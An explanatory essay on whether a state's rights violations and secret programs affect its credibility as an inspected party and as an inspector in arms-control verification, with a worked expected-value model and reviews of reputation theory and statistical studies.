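# How a State's Own Rights Violations Affect Its Credibility in Verification and Arms-Control Agreements

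## What verification is and why conduct at home might matter to it

Arms-control agreements limit the weapons or military activities of the states that sign them, and most give each party some way to check on the others, which is usually called verification. Verification can use satellites, exchanged data, inspectors who walk through a missile base, or all three. The nuclear treaties between the United States and the Soviet Union depended on it, and an agreement on advanced AI between the United States and China would need some form of it. People have long disagreed about whether a state that does the checking becomes a less believable partner if it breaks the law in how it treats its own people or foreigners, or hides its conduct from them. Politicians and dissidents have said for half a century that it does. Many arms-control specialists reply that the question is irrelevant.

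### Monitoring, verification and a count of missiles

Specialists distinguish monitoring, which means collecting data that bear on whether a party keeps an agreement, from verification, which in the strict sense means judging from those data whether it does. Ifft, in *Witness for the Prosecution*, an essay on international inspection bodies, places that judgment at the political level and notes that popular usage calls both activities "verification". *Coming to Terms with Security* (2003), a handbook from UNIDIR, the United Nations' disarmament research institute, uses the wider sense, which covers gathering information, analyzing it and reaching a judgment.

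Suppose that two rival states agree to keep no more than 500 long-range missiles each, with at most three warheads on any missile. Each first monitors the other with its national technical means, the satellites, radars and listening posts that it can operate from outside the other's territory without permission. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control* (2011), the United States and Russia would run such systems with or without a treaty because they also supply ordinary intelligence. Analysts can count silos and launchers in satellite photographs, but inspectors have to visit the site to count the warheads under a missile's nose cone.

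On-site inspection covers visits by foreign teams, manned posts outside a factory gate, and sensors installed inside the other country. Unlike satellite monitoring, it needs the host's consent, which is normally given in a treaty. START, the US-Soviet strategic arms treaty of 1991, used inspections to check how many warheads each side's missiles carried. The two sides exchanged a database of their missiles and warheads, and each could then arrive at short notice, choose deployed missiles at random and confirm that they carried no more warheads than listed. Hosts keep some protection under what negotiators call managed access. UNIDIR explains that they may shroud equipment, switch off certain computers and confine visitors to designated areas.

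Suppose the inspectors find a fourth warhead. According to Ifft, inspection teams may record an "ambiguity" but not a "violation". Their government then has to decide, with incomplete information, whether the cause is a clerical error, a disagreement about the treaty's wording or a deliberate breach. No treaty is fully verifiable. Since the 1970s, Washington's working standard has been high confidence of detecting a militarily significant violation early enough to respond. In the 1980s, the Reagan administration also asked for the ability to detect smaller breaches.

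### Two ways of being believed

In the missile example, each state is both an inspector and an inspected party, and its partner has to form a belief about how it will act in each role. A state's credibility as an inspected party is how far others believe it will keep the limits it accepts, with no extra missiles in a warehouse and no fourth warhead. Its credibility as an inspector is how far others believe it will use its access only to check compliance. A state can be credible in one role but not the other, because a government might honor every limit it signs and still use each visit to map the other side's defenses.

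States have mistrusted inspectors since nuclear arms control began. In 1955 President Eisenhower proposed "Open Skies", under which American and Soviet reconnaissance aircraft would fly freely over each other's territory and the two governments would exchange blueprints of their military establishments. *The politics of verification*, a 1985 study from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), accepts that American fear of a surprise attack was genuine. It also cites documents showing that the United States then had the weapons to strike Soviet nuclear forces and mainly lacked a good list of targets, which the overflights would have supplied. The Soviet Union rejected the proposal. A photograph that provides evidence of compliance can also be used for targeting, so a host has to ask who will receive it. Americans felt some of this reluctance too. William Colby, a former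 head of the CIA, doubted that the aircraft maker Lockheed would welcome Soviet colonels walking through its secret workshops.

An inspecting state also makes accusations, and third countries must decide whether to believe them. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the United States promised United Nations inspectors incriminating information about Iraqi weapons but failed to produce it. Ifft concluded that once it was clear the weapons were not there, most of the world would trust the findings of respected international bodies more than those of any single country.

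### The claim in its classic forms

Andrei Sakharov, the physicist behind the Soviet hydrogen bomb and later one of the country's most prominent dissidents, won the Nobel Peace Prize in 1975. The Soviet authorities would not let him travel to Oslo. Fouche and Adomaitis reported for Reuters in 2025 that he gave his acceptance speech to a Norwegian diplomat on a Moscow street so that his wife could read it at the ceremony.

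In his Nobel lecture, *Peace, Progress, Human Rights*, Sakharov (1975) said that "international confidence, mutual understanding, disarmament, and international security are inconceivable without an open society". By an open society he meant one with freedom of information and conscience, and the rights to publish, to travel and to choose one's country. He wanted international inspection groups to verify disarmament, and he held that such control "presupposes greater social openness".

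Sakharov's argument can rest on what outsiders are able to find out, whether or not Soviet leaders were liars. Where newspapers print freely, scientists travel and citizens complain in public, a forbidden factory is harder to hide, and people other than foreign inspectors might notice it.

Ronald Reagan made a different argument eleven years later, just after he and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev had discussed deep cuts in nuclear arms at Reykjavik without reaching agreement. A government that "will break faith with its own people", he said in his *Address to the Nation on Iceland* (1986), "cannot be trusted to keep faith with foreign powers". This claim about character assumes that a state has a general reputation for being reliable or unreliable, so that its treatment of a dissident is evidence of what it will do with a missile limit. If reputation is instead issue-specific, others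 judge a state's conduct on arms by its past conduct on arms.

Reagan used weaker versions of the argument in the same month. In his *Remarks at a White House Briefing on Soviet-United States Relations* (1986), a week before the address, he spoke of Yuri Orlov, a founding member of the group that monitored Soviet compliance with the Helsinki accords of 1975. Reagan said the Soviet state had persecuted Orlov for pressing it to live up to its human rights commitments in those accords. The abuse at home accompanied the breach of an international agreement, so it takes a much smaller inference to doubt Soviet compliance with other agreements. A day later, with Orlov beside him, Reagan (1986) said that without Soviet movement on human rights there would not be the "political atmosphere" for lasting progress on other issues. This claim concerns what the American side would be willing to support,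 and it could be true even if the Soviet Union fully complied with every arms treaty.

Reagan also did not act as if the strong version settled the matter. In the Iceland address, he kept open an offer to eliminate all American and Soviet ballistic missiles by 1996, which would have made little sense if he thought Soviet promises were worthless. He planned to guard against cheating with a missile defense, which he called an insurance policy. *National Security Decision Directive 260*, published by the Office of the Historian, gives a pattern of Soviet noncompliance as the primary reason he stopped observing the limits of the SALT agreements of the 1970s. He based that judgment on the Soviet Union's record with arms agreements, not on its prison camps.

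### Three kinds of practice

A rights violation is any breach by a state of rights that its own law or international law protects, from illegal wiretaps to killing. A secret practice is an activity that a government hides from the public and from treaty partners, whether or not a court would find it unlawful. Treaty partners can learn more from the relevant conduct if they sort it into open abuse of citizens, secret unlawful programs, and abuses against foreigners.

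Sakharov described open abuse when he named more than a hundred prisoners in his lecture. Emigration bans and trials for circulating religious literature are also open abuse. Such conduct shows that a government will use force against people who cannot resist it. It shows little about deceit, since the government acts under its own statutes and often wants the public to know. A treaty partner might reasonably conclude that the state is cruel and still expect it to keep a bargain with an equal that can retaliate. Sakharov drew the more worrying inference that a population afraid to speak will not report a violation.

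The lesson is almost the reverse for a secret unlawful program, such as one that intercepts communications without the warrants the law requires. The harm to any one person may be slight, but the government has shown that it can set aside a legal limit, keep many officials quiet about it and mislead the legislators or judges who are supposed to watch. A state needs those abilities to cheat on a treaty, so the discovery bears directly on its credibility as an inspected party. But its treaty partner learns of the program only because the secrecy failed, and a leak, a lawsuit or a parliamentary inquiry is also evidence that secrets in that country tend to come out.

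Abuses against foreigners affect the treaty partner most directly, because its own nationals may be the victims. Shortly before the Reykjavik summit, Reagan described how the Soviet authorities had arrested the American journalist Nicholas Daniloff, on charges Reagan called trumped-up, after the United States arrested a Soviet spy at the United Nations. A government about to send inspectors into such a country has an obvious reason to take such an arrest into account. Unlawful spying on foreigners matters when the state sends inspectors of its own, because it suggests what they might do once the other side has let them in, even if the state treats its citizens well.

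### The opposing view

States verify agreements because they do not trust each other. On this view, a state needs only to be able to catch the other cheating in time, and the other's treatment of dissidents has no bearing on that. American politicians professed this distrust so often during the Cold War that SIPRI called it a "credibility ritual". Walter Mondale, the Democratic candidate for president in 1984, said in a televised debate that he did not trust the Russians, and Colby, by then a public advocate of arms control, said much the same. Multilateral treaties do not rely on trust either. They generally apply the same checks to every party, whether or not it is likely to cheat, so UNIDIR describes the system as based on "not intentions but capabilities". The International Atomic Energy Agency spends enormous resources confirming that countries use nuclear material peacefully, though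 only a tiny minority of them might ever break the rules.

SIPRI also rejected the inference from character, a year before Reagan put it in its best-known form. The study finds "no logical connection" between how tightly a state controls information and politics at home and how faithfully it keeps its agreements. A centralized state may even be a more reliable partner, because its legislature is unlikely to block an agreement its leader has signed, and its lower officials have less room to undermine it. The United States, by contrast, signed SALT II in 1979 but never ratified it. States with very similar political systems have also often distrusted each other for long periods.

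These points are a stronger reply to Reagan's argument than to Sakharov's. Even if repression doesn't make a government less reliable, it might silence the people who would have told outsiders about a breach. More inspectors could make up for part of that loss, but probably not all of it.

The argument from distrust also assumes that monitoring is decisive, and often it is not. SIPRI discusses a case in which a state moves a permitted number of missiles among a much larger number of shelters and opens some shelters at random for the other side's satellites. In a made-up example, the state may keep 100 missiles among 1,000 shelters, and it opens 50. An honest state would reveal about 5 missiles on average, and a state with 50 extra missiles would reveal between 7 and 8. The chance of revealing exactly 6 is about 16 percent if the state is honest and about 14 percent if it is cheating, so that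 result hardly helps to tell the two apart. After seeing the same photographs, an analyst who began with a 10 percent suspicion of cheating would end at 9 percent, and one who began at 60 percent would end at 58. Their conclusions would still depend mostly on their initial opinions.

Opening 500 shelters would settle the matter, since the expected counts would then be 50 and 75. But the shelters are meant to hide the missiles' locations from an enemy, so no state will readily open half of them at once. A state's character can therefore matter when the parties will not tolerate enough checking to be conclusive.

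It is fairly well established that governments' beliefs about a partner affect how much verification they seek. UNIDIR says that the amount the parties need depends partly on the trust that already exists between them. The Moscow Treaty of 2002, which limited American and Russian strategic warheads, contained no verification provisions. In Senate testimony quoted by the Congressional Research Service, Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld said that neither side had an interest in evading terms that merely wrote down reductions both had already announced. His argument rested on Russia's interests, not its conduct at home. Whether rights violations shape governments' beliefs about a partner is a separate question that requires its own evidence.

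The opposing view is weakest on whether the inspectors can be trusted. Verification can replace trust in the inspected state, but it also exposes that state to the inspectors, and more verification means more exposure. UNIDIR observes that states that regard each other as enemies want a high level of verifiability but as little intrusion as possible into their own military affairs. The host can protect some secrets with shrouds and restricted routes. For the rest, it has only its estimate of how the inspectors will behave, and a record of unlawful spying on foreigners by the inspecting state is evidence of how they might.

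## How a disclosed violation changes another state's decision to sign

Suppose two governments have negotiated a treaty under which each will inspect the other's missile bases. Shortly before they sign, newspapers reveal that one of them has been running an unlawful secret program. The other government, the partner, has to decide whether the treaty is still worth signing. Both kinds of credibility affect that decision. A simple expected-value calculation helps to separate them and to work out how much of the damage better inspections could repair.

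### The partner's calculation

Let G be what the partner gains if the exposed state complies, and q the probability that it will. If the exposed state cheats, the partner's inspectors catch it with probability d. The partner then ends up at zero, no better or worse off than if there had been no treaty. If the inspectors miss the cheating, the partner suffers a loss L. The partner must also let the exposed state's inspectors into its own bases. They misuse that access with probability m, perhaps by mapping targets, and the harm to the partner is S. The value of signing is then

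V = qG − (1 − q)(1 − d)L − mS

and the partner signs if V is above zero. The exposed state's credibility as an inspected party is q, and its credibility as an inspector is 1 − m.

The numbers in this example are illustrative, not estimates for any real treaty. G is 1, L is 10 and S is 4, so undetected cheating would hurt the partner ten times as much as a working treaty would help it. Before the disclosure, the partner puts q at 0.8, d at 0.9 and m at 0.1. The treaty is worth 0.8 − 0.2 − 0.4 = 0.2 to the partner, so it signs. The expected loss from misused access (0.4) is already twice the expected loss from undetected cheating (0.2).

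How far q falls after the disclosure depends on how much more likely such a program is in a state that will cheat than in one that will comply. Suppose 60 percent of states that will cheat have such a program, and 20 percent of states that will comply do. Of 100 states that look like this one, 80 comply, and 16 of those have a program. The other 20 cheat, and 12 of those have one. So 16 of the 28 states with a program comply, which makes the new q about 0.57. This calculation is Bayes' rule, the standard way to revise a probability given new evidence. The treaty is now worth about −0.26 to the partner, so it refuses to sign. It still thinks compliance is more likely than cheating, but with these stakes it needs q to be at least 0.7.

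Negotiators might respond with more frequent inspections that raise d to 0.99. The expected loss from undetected cheating then falls from 0.43 to 0.04, and the treaty is worth signing again, with a net expected value of about 0.13. Any d above 0.96 would make it worth signing.

That remedy fails if the disclosure also makes the partner doubt the exposed state's inspectors. Suppose the program spied on foreigners, and the partner raises m from 0.1 to 0.3. The expected harm from misuse rises to 1.2, more than the partner could gain even if the other side kept the treaty perfectly.

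| Situation | q | d | m | Value of signing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the disclosure | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| The disclosure lowers q | 0.57 | 0.90 | 0.10 | −0.26 |
| Negotiators improve detection | 0.57 | 0.99 | 0.10 | 0.13 |
| The disclosure raises m as well | 0.57 | 0.99 | 0.30 | −0.67 |
| Detection is perfect | 0.57 | 1.00 | 0.30 | −0.63 |
| Compliance is certain | 1.00 | any | 0.30 | −0.20 |

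Better detection can partly replace trust in the inspected party, but it does not restrain inspectors from the state whose violation was disclosed.

The assumption that detected cheating leaves the partner at zero is generous. In *Security in an Age of Anxiety*, Chayes (2006) revisited the strategist Fred Iklé's question, "After Detection ... What?", and doubted that sanctions would deter leaders determined to build nuclear weapons. If the partner loses 0.5 when it catches a cheat, say because it has to rearm in a hurry, the treaty is still worth 0.11 before the disclosure. Afterwards, with m back at 0.1, its value is slightly below zero even with perfect detection.

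The calculation also treats q as fixed, which errs in the opposite direction, because a state that expects to be caught is less likely to cheat. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) built a fuller model in which the inspected state weighs the chance of discovery before deciding whether to arm in secret. With sufficient monitoring, they argue, there is "no need for trust" and it doesn't matter whether either side has aggressive aims. In their model, if inspections revealed only whether a state was complying, the two sides could always make a deal, however great the temptation to cheat. On this account, better detection would repair more of the damage to q than the table suggests.

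### Why more inspection needs more trust in the inspector

In the third row of the table, d rises while m stays the same. That is hard to arrange in a reciprocal treaty, because the partner must usually grant the other side the same access it gets. If the extra visits give the exposed state's inspectors more opportunities to spy, and m rises even slightly, from 0.1 to 0.15, the value of signing is −0.07, and the partner is better off not signing despite the improved detection.

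In Coe and Vaynman's theory, monitoring has to reveal enough that the inspected state would not risk arming, but not so much that the inspecting state would rather attack or build up its own forces than keep the bargain. If the inspecting state needs more monitoring than the inspected state can safely allow, the two cannot agree on any level of inspection. Even an inspecting state that sincerely wants a deal may be unable to credibly promise not to exploit what it learns. Coe and Vaynman explain Iraq's obstruction of international inspectors before the 2003 war in the same way.

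Reputation has no effect on this point in the model, because each state knows exactly how much the other would gain by exploiting its access. Real governments have to guess at that gain. Learning that a state has spied unlawfully gives its partner better grounds for the guess, and the disclosure enters the partner's calculation through m.

How much an inspection harms the inspected state depends on what inspectors could see besides the weapons they came to count. Coe and Vaynman compare a ban on producing fissile material, the fuel of nuclear weapons, with a ban on turning it into bombs. Production needs a few large plants that are hard to disguise, but a state could assemble bombs at many military bases, so inspectors would have to enter places full of unrelated secrets. Coe and Vaynman also compare states. Inspectors learn little that outsiders don't already know where the press is free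 and civilian firms own the relevant sites, but the same visit might expose corruption, a weak economy or dissent among officers where the government controls the press and the army owns the sites. This adds to Sakharov's case for openness, because a government that hides a great deal from its own citizens has reason to refuse inspectors even if it is keeping the treaty.

Open societies also refuse access. Chayes, a former under secretary of the US Air Force, described how the United States pressed for intrusive inspection of chemical weapons in the 1980s and then resisted it at home. Senator Jesse Helms insisted on 28 conditions before the United States ratified the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1997. One let the government refuse a challenge inspection on national security grounds, and another kept inspectors from taking samples out of the country. Chayes thought that this had given other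 states an excuse to do the same. She also noted that verifying limits on biological weapons requires more intrusion than verifying limits on Cold War missiles did, and provides much less reassurance. In the calculation, this means a larger mS with a smaller improvement in d.

A partner can avoid this problem if it finds ways to raise d without admitting anyone. Satellites help monitor large, fixed weapons, but Chayes warned that even a sensor 20 kilometers away may be too far to detect smaller ones. For agreements on AI, *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) lists five methods that require little or no access, including thermal imaging of data centers and analysis of customs records, and gives a way to evade each. New technology will not necessarily make the problem easier. *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) points out that small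 satellites and AI can help a state check compliance but also gain a military advantage from what it sees.

### When a violation is news

The drop from 0.8 to 0.57 came from assuming that a cheating state was three times as likely as a compliant one to run the program. Theories of reputation differ mainly on whether that ratio is realistic for a breach unrelated to weapons.

The legal scholar Andrew Guzman has the most optimistic view of what reputation can do. In *Reputation and International Law* (2006), he describes a state's reputation as other states' belief about how much it will sacrifice to keep its word. They expect a state with a good reputation to comply if it must sacrifice no more than some amount X, and a state with a bad reputation to comply only up to a smaller amount Y. Both comply when the sacrifice is less than Y and neither does when it is more than X, so observers can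 tell them apart only when it falls between the two. For example, Iceland would not improve its reputation by keeping a promise not to invade Lesotho, and a country in the middle of a civil war would do little damage to its reputation by neglecting an environmental treaty.

On this theory, a partner should ask whether it expected the violation. Many governments assume that their rivals spy on foreigners whether or not the law allows it. If 90 percent of cheating states and 80 percent of complying ones would run such a program, the disclosure lowers q only from 0.8 to 0.78. The treaty is still worth 0.16, so the partner signs. Similarly, a partner learns less from unlawful detentions in the weeks after a terrorist attack, when many other governments would also have been tempted, than from the same conduct in a calm year.

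In a 2006 essay, Guzman left open whether a breach on one subject damages a state's reputation on others, though he thought complete separation implausible. In a later book, he compared the damage to ripples on a lake, which weaken with distance from the point of impact. He reasoned that a state that breaks any obligation probably cares less about the future in general. A wiretapping scandal is only distantly related to an arms treaty, so it should do little damage to the state's reputation for keeping one.

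Brewster (2009), in *The limits of reputation on compliance*, objected that such a theory can accommodate any result. When the United States imposed steel tariffs in 2002 in breach of trade law, one could use the theory to predict lasting damage to American credibility in every field, or damage confined to a few politically sensitive industries. Guzman's best defense is that reputation operates at the margin and need not outweigh everything else. The partner in the example began with a q of 0.8 and needed 0.7 to sign. A disclosure only about 1.7 times as likely to come from a cheating state as from a compliant one would have been enough to stop it from signing. A small effect on reputation could decide a close case like this and make no difference to a treaty that was clearly worth having.

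A violation might also make the exposed state appear more dangerous. *Reputational Costs Beyond Treaty Exclusion*, a law review article, argues that the usual account of reputation is too narrow because it counts only exclusion from future treaties, and that breaches of international law can also mark a state as a security threat. A partner that saw the exposed state as a threat would expect more harm from the same act of cheating or spying. If L rose to 15 and S to 6, with q and m unchanged, the original treaty would be worth −0.1.

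### Reputations confined to one subject

In *Reputation, Compliance, and International Law*, George Downs and Michael Jones (2002) reject the idea that a breach in one field normally affects a state's credibility in others. They observe that the same state often keeps some kinds of agreement much better than others, and that its partners would be foolish to ignore the difference. They give the example of a teenager who claims to be an expert programmer and then botches a website. A family that has known him for years will stop trusting his programming but will still let him look after the house.

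In Downs and Jones's theory, a breach should lower confidence in another agreement only if the two agreements become harder or easier to keep for similar reasons and the state values the other agreement no more than the one it broke. A human rights breach will seldom meet both conditions for a missile treaty with a powerful rival. Domestic unrest may make it harder to respect prisoners' rights without making extra missiles more attractive, and the state probably values the missile treaty more. Downs and Jones therefore expected breaches of human rights treaties to have narrow consequences, though they allowed that the damage to a state's social standing might be larger.

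Downs and Jones also explained why governments punish human rights abuses by withholding cooperation elsewhere. A government worried about a partner's reliability would pull back where it had the most to lose from another breach, while one trying to force a change of behavior would pull back where it could hurt the offender most. The United States at times threatened to oppose China's entry into the World Trade Organization over human rights, but it did not threaten to shut China out of arms or environmental agreements. Downs and Jones considered this coercion, which implied nothing about whether Washington expected China to break a trade deal. Similarly, a leader who ties arms talks to the release of prisoners may be using the talks as leverage and have no new doubts about compliance.

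The theory allows more spillover than its conclusion suggests. Downs and Jones acknowledge that a shock to a state's security is likely to affect its human rights commitments too. A government that starts unlawful surveillance because it fears attack might hide some missiles for the same reason. Their condition about value still limits the damage, since the government could give up a privacy rule much more readily than a treaty that restrains its main enemy.

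Their argument is even less reassuring about inspectors. Spying through an inspection team and spying by other unlawful means have much the same motive, and the same intelligence service may do both, so a reputation confined to one subject would cover both. Even on this narrow view, disclosure of unlawful foreign surveillance might raise m, the more damaging change in the example, while leaving q almost unchanged. A state that valued the treaty highly might order its spies to leave the inspections alone, but its partner could not easily tell whether it had.

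Downs and Jones also make an exception for new states and for governments that break sharply with the past. These have no long record to divide by subject, so other states judge them on whatever evidence there is. The same reasoning might apply to a treaty on a new subject, where even a long-established state has no record of compliance.

### Whose reputation it is

Guzman's theory treats a state almost as a single long-lived person. Brewster pointed out that governments make the decisions, and governments change. Her main example was the detention of terrorism suspects at Guantánamo Bay, which many commentators said had damaged the American reputation for complying with international law. If observers blamed the Bush administration, a new president with different views could repair most of the damage. If they blamed the voters who tolerated the policy, repair would require a series of moderate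 governments. If they concluded that the American constitution leaves any president too much discretion in wartime, that belief would be very hard to change without constitutional reform or a long history of restraint.

A partner must decide which of these explanations is right before it can revise q. Suppose the treaty will run for equal periods under the exposed government and its successor, and the partner expects the successor to be as reliable as it once thought the exposed government was. Averaging 0.57 for the exposed government and 0.8 for its successor gives a q of about 0.69, just short of the 0.7 the partner needs. The partner may then be wiser to wait for an election than to demand more inspections.

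Brewster added that a breach need not lower confidence in a state's other commitments. Other states might expect a newly elected Green government to break a trade agreement that restricts environmental rules, but to keep environmental treaties better than its predecessor did. By the same reasoning, a government that spies unlawfully because it is terrified of nuclear smuggling might be an unusually dependable party to a nuclear treaty.

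The best reply to her argument applies specifically to secret programs. An election replaces ministers, but it usually leaves the intelligence agencies, their staff and their legal powers in place. A new president can announce that a prison has closed, and journalists can check that the cells are empty. Outsiders have no comparable way to confirm that an agency has stopped intercepting their messages. So a change of government might restore much of the exposed state's credibility as an inspected party, but much less of its credibility as an inspector.

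### Whether past conduct matters at all

A more radical school holds that governments pay little attention to each other's past behavior. Press (2004), in *The Credibility of Power*, studied how German leaders judged British and French threats during the crises of the 1930s. He found that they relied on the military balance rather than on which commitments Britain and France had kept, believing the threats when the balance favored the Allies and dismissing them when it shifted toward Germany. Mercer (1996), in *Reputation and International Politics*, examined crises before the First World War and concluded that a nation's reputation is not worth fighting for. A partner that accepted this view would set q according to what the exposed state stood to gain from cheating now. Rumsfeld's defense of the Moscow Treaty followed the same reasoning.

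Statistical studies have since challenged this view, and it is also difficult to apply to treaties. Press and Mercer wrote about threats and resolve, which is a state's willingness to risk war. In a crisis, leaders can compare armies and ask how much the other side cares about the disputed territory. A treaty partner worries about weapons it cannot see, and it can learn little about them from a favorable balance of visible forces. Leaders also cannot observe another state's interests directly, so they infer them partly from its past actions. By the time a crisis begins, they may have absorbed those inferences so thoroughly that they no longer mention them.

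Mercer's psychological argument also implies that disclosures matter more than his conclusion suggests. He argued that people tend to attribute a rival's unwelcome behavior to its character and its welcome behavior to its circumstances. A state that backs down in a crisis therefore gains little reputation for weakness among its adversaries, because they attribute the retreat to the situation. An adversary targeted by an unlawful spying program would be inclined to treat the program as evidence of the state's character, and perhaps to give that evidence too much weight. An ally that was not a target might well excuse the same program.

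The emphasis on interests is most persuasive when applied to inspectors. Any capable rival would benefit from a look inside the partner's bases, and the partner knows this before any disclosure, so it should start with a high m that a disclosure would raise very little. In the example, the treaty loses all its value once m reaches 0.15, even with q at its original 0.8. A partner that reasoned purely from interests would therefore insist on shrouded equipment and restricted routes with every rival. If those measures could not keep m below 0.15, it would refuse to sign even with a state that had never been caught breaking the law.

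## What statistics and survey experiments show

In the worked example, the partner had to guess how much a disclosure should lower q, its estimate of how likely the other state is to comply, and raise m, its estimate of how likely the other state's inspectors are to misuse their access. The closest statistical research covers which governments start wars, how foreign publics react to misconduct, and what happens to a state's later agreements after it withdraws from one. Some of these findings are fairly solid, but none of them measures the changes in q or m directly, and applying them to an inspection treaty requires some extrapolation.

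### Rights records and war

If Reagan was right that a government which breaks faith with its own people will break faith with foreigners, abusive governments should behave worse abroad. In *Human Rights and National Security* (2004), the legal scholar William Burke-White looked for that pattern in the major international conflicts between 1990 and 2003. He counted an attack as aggression unless it was self-defense or had the backing of the United Nations Security Council. If a broad coalition had acted, that backing could come afterwards. To assess how each aggressor treated its own citizens, he used reports from the US State Department and human rights groups, along with ratings from Freedom House, an American organization that scores political rights and civil liberties from 1 (most free) to 7 (least free).

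Iraq had the worst possible scores, 7 and 7, when it invaded Kuwait in 1990. Angola, Burundi, Rwanda and Uganda sent troops into Congo after 1998, and Burke-White found systematic abuse in all four, although Uganda's 5 and 5 made it "partially free". Ethiopia (5 and 5) and Eritrea (7 and 5) fought each other in 1999. Yugoslavia (6 and 6) attacked Kosovo in what he treated as a quasi-international war. He found that no two states that respected human rights fought a war against each other in the period.

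That makes eight abusive aggressors, but Burke-White found them by starting with wars and then examining the governments that fought them. A treaty partner starts with a government's record and has to predict whether it will attack. Suppose, for illustration, that 60 governments had similarly bad records in those years. A partner that expected aggression from all of them would have been wrong about 52, or 87 percent. Burke-White accepted that some abusive states will never be aggressors. He thought Algeria lacked the military means and Saudi Arabia the resolve.

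His treatment of wars fought by democracies is less convincing, because no legal verdict on NATO's bombing of Yugoslavia in 1999 or the American-led invasion of Iraq in 2003 could have counted against his theory. The bombing falls outside his study if it was lawful, since it was then not aggression. His theory also allows for it if it was unlawful, because states that respected human rights were attacking an abusive one partly to protect its people. He reasoned the same way about Iraq, though he called it a hard case and acknowledged that weapons were the main justification.

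Burke-White did not claim statistical proof, because there were too few wars. He also noted that his method could not separate the effect of abuse from the effects of economic development, the system of government or the makeup of the population. This problem, called confounding, can produce a strong correlation between abuse and war even if abuse has no effect. In a hypothetical group of 100 democracies and 100 dictatorships, 10 of the democracies and 80 of the dictatorships are abusive. In a given decade, 2 percent of the democracies and 10 percent of the dictatorships start a war, whether or not they are abusive. About 9 percent of the abusive states would then start a war, compared with about 3.5 percent of the others.

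Wealth can create a misleading correlation in the same way, since a poor government may have badly trained police and also little trade to lose in a war. Power matters too, because it affects whether a state can fight far from home, however it treats its citizens. Causation can also run from war to abuse. Burke-White's evidence against Ethiopia includes the deportation or displacement of 400,000 civilians in 1999, the year in which he dates its war with Eritrea, so the war may have caused some of the abuse.

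Later researchers tried to separate the effects of rights from those of democracy. *The Constructivist Peace*, a post on the political science blog Duck of Minerva, summarizes three of their studies. David Sobek, Rodwan Abouharb and Christopher Ingram, in *The Human Rights Peace* (2006), found that states with good rights records were more peaceful with one another whether or not they were democracies. Mary Caprioli and Peter Trumbore found that a state's rights record predicted interstate violence even after controlling for its type of government. Peterson and Graham extended the argument to abusers, whose peaceful relations with one another they attributed to shared norms. This extension complicates Reagan's claim, because if governments get along when they treat their citizens alike, a bad record that worries some partners would reassure those that are also abusers.

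Controlling for the type of government removes the error in the made-up example. Wealth, power and wartime repression each need their own control. These controls matter to a treaty partner because it already knows whether the other state is a democracy, how rich it is and how large its army is, so the rights record is useful only if it adds to that knowledge. These studies give some reason to think it does, at least for predicting war.

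However, war is a poor proxy for cheating on a treaty, because an invading army crosses the border in full view, while a government that hides missiles needs secrecy and disciplined officials. The measures are also too coarse to register the kind of disclosure discussed so far. Burke-White classed the United States in 2003 as a state that respects human rights, despite the detentions at Guantánamo Bay, because its constitution guarantees basic liberties. A newly exposed wiretapping program would not have moved it into the other group. His comparison is therefore more informative about Saddam Hussein's Iraq than about an unlawful program in a powerful democracy. For a government whose abuses are already well known, it might help a partner choose a starting value for q, but not decide how to react to the next scandal.

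Burke-White also proposed using rights records as a signal of intentions. Iran could hardly prove that it had no secret weapons program, he argued, but it could greatly expand freedom of speech, assembly and belief, and other states should read that as a sign of peaceful aims. Releasing a few prisoners would not be enough; he had in mind changes that are hard to reverse, such as courts that can review government actions or limits on the police. Such a reform can be no more reliable as a signal than the link between abuse and aggression. It might still help a treaty partner for the reason Sakharov gave, by making a breach harder to hide.

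### Foreign opinion and what governments do

Reagan also said that Soviet abuses spoiled the political atmosphere for agreements. For that to happen, people in other countries must dislike what a state does, and their governments must take notice. Goldsmith and Horiuchi tested whether governments take notice in *In Search of Soft Power* (2012). They used Gallup International polls, taken in 58 countries between June 2002 and May 2003, that asked whether American foreign policy had a positive effect, a negative effect or no effect on the respondent's own country. They subtracted the share of negative answers from the share of positive answers and compared the result with three decisions governments made in 2003.

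Goldsmith and Horiuchi looked at whether a country sent troops to Iraq, whether it brought into force an agreement not to surrender Americans to the International Criminal Court without Washington's consent, and how often it voted with the United States on United Nations resolutions that the State Department considered important. They expected opinion to matter most where the public was paying attention. The international press published about ten times as many articles a month on the Iraq war as on the court, and usually more than twenty times as many as on the General Assembly.

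The table first gives plain averages for the 29 countries with less favorable opinions and the 29 with more favorable ones. It then gives estimates from a statistical model with eleven controls, including alliances, American aid, trade, wealth and democracy. These estimates compare a country whose opinion is one standard deviation below the mean with one whose opinion is one standard deviation above it.

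| Decision in 2003 | Less favorable half | More favorable half | Model, low opinion | Model, high opinion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sent troops to Iraq | 21% | 55% | 0.2% | 64.1% |
| Immunity agreement in force | 10% | 31% | 0.8% | 5.6% |
| Votes that matched the American vote | 52% | 51% | 47.5% | 55.8% |

The estimate for troops is too precise to take literally. Only 22 of the 58 countries sent any, and the model uses twelve variables to explain which ones did. When Goldsmith and Horiuchi added the controls, the coefficient on opinion rose from 1.90 to 10.26. Without controls, their model implies a rise from about 20 to about 57 percent, which is still large but much closer to the plain averages.

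Leaders who had already decided to send troops might have won public support first, so the decision could explain the opinion. To guard against this, Goldsmith and Horiuchi repeated the analysis without the poll taken after the invasion. The results for troops and voting held, but the result for immunity agreements was no longer statistically significant. In another check, they used only the part of opinion predicted by people's general liking for the United States and Americans. That left 25 countries, and only the result for troops held. Robert Keohane and Peter Katzenstein had earlier found that anti-American views had no effect on a range of diplomatic issues. Goldsmith and Horiuchi suggested that part of the difference arose because the earlier study used Washington's list of 49 coalition members, some of which had sent no soldiers.

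Comparing Bulgaria and Turkey shows how public opinion can stop an agreement that leaders want. In the 2002 poll, 15 percent of Bulgarians thought American policy was good for their country and 28 percent thought it was bad. Bulgaria's parliament supported taking part in the Iraq war by 165 votes to none, with 48 abstentions. In Turkey, 14 percent had a favorable view, almost the same as in Bulgaria, but 66 percent had an unfavorable one. The Turkish cabinet agreed to let American forces open a northern front from Turkish territory, and Washington promised $26 billion. Members of parliament received hundreds of text messages a day urging them to refuse, and parliament rejected the plan on March 1, 2003.

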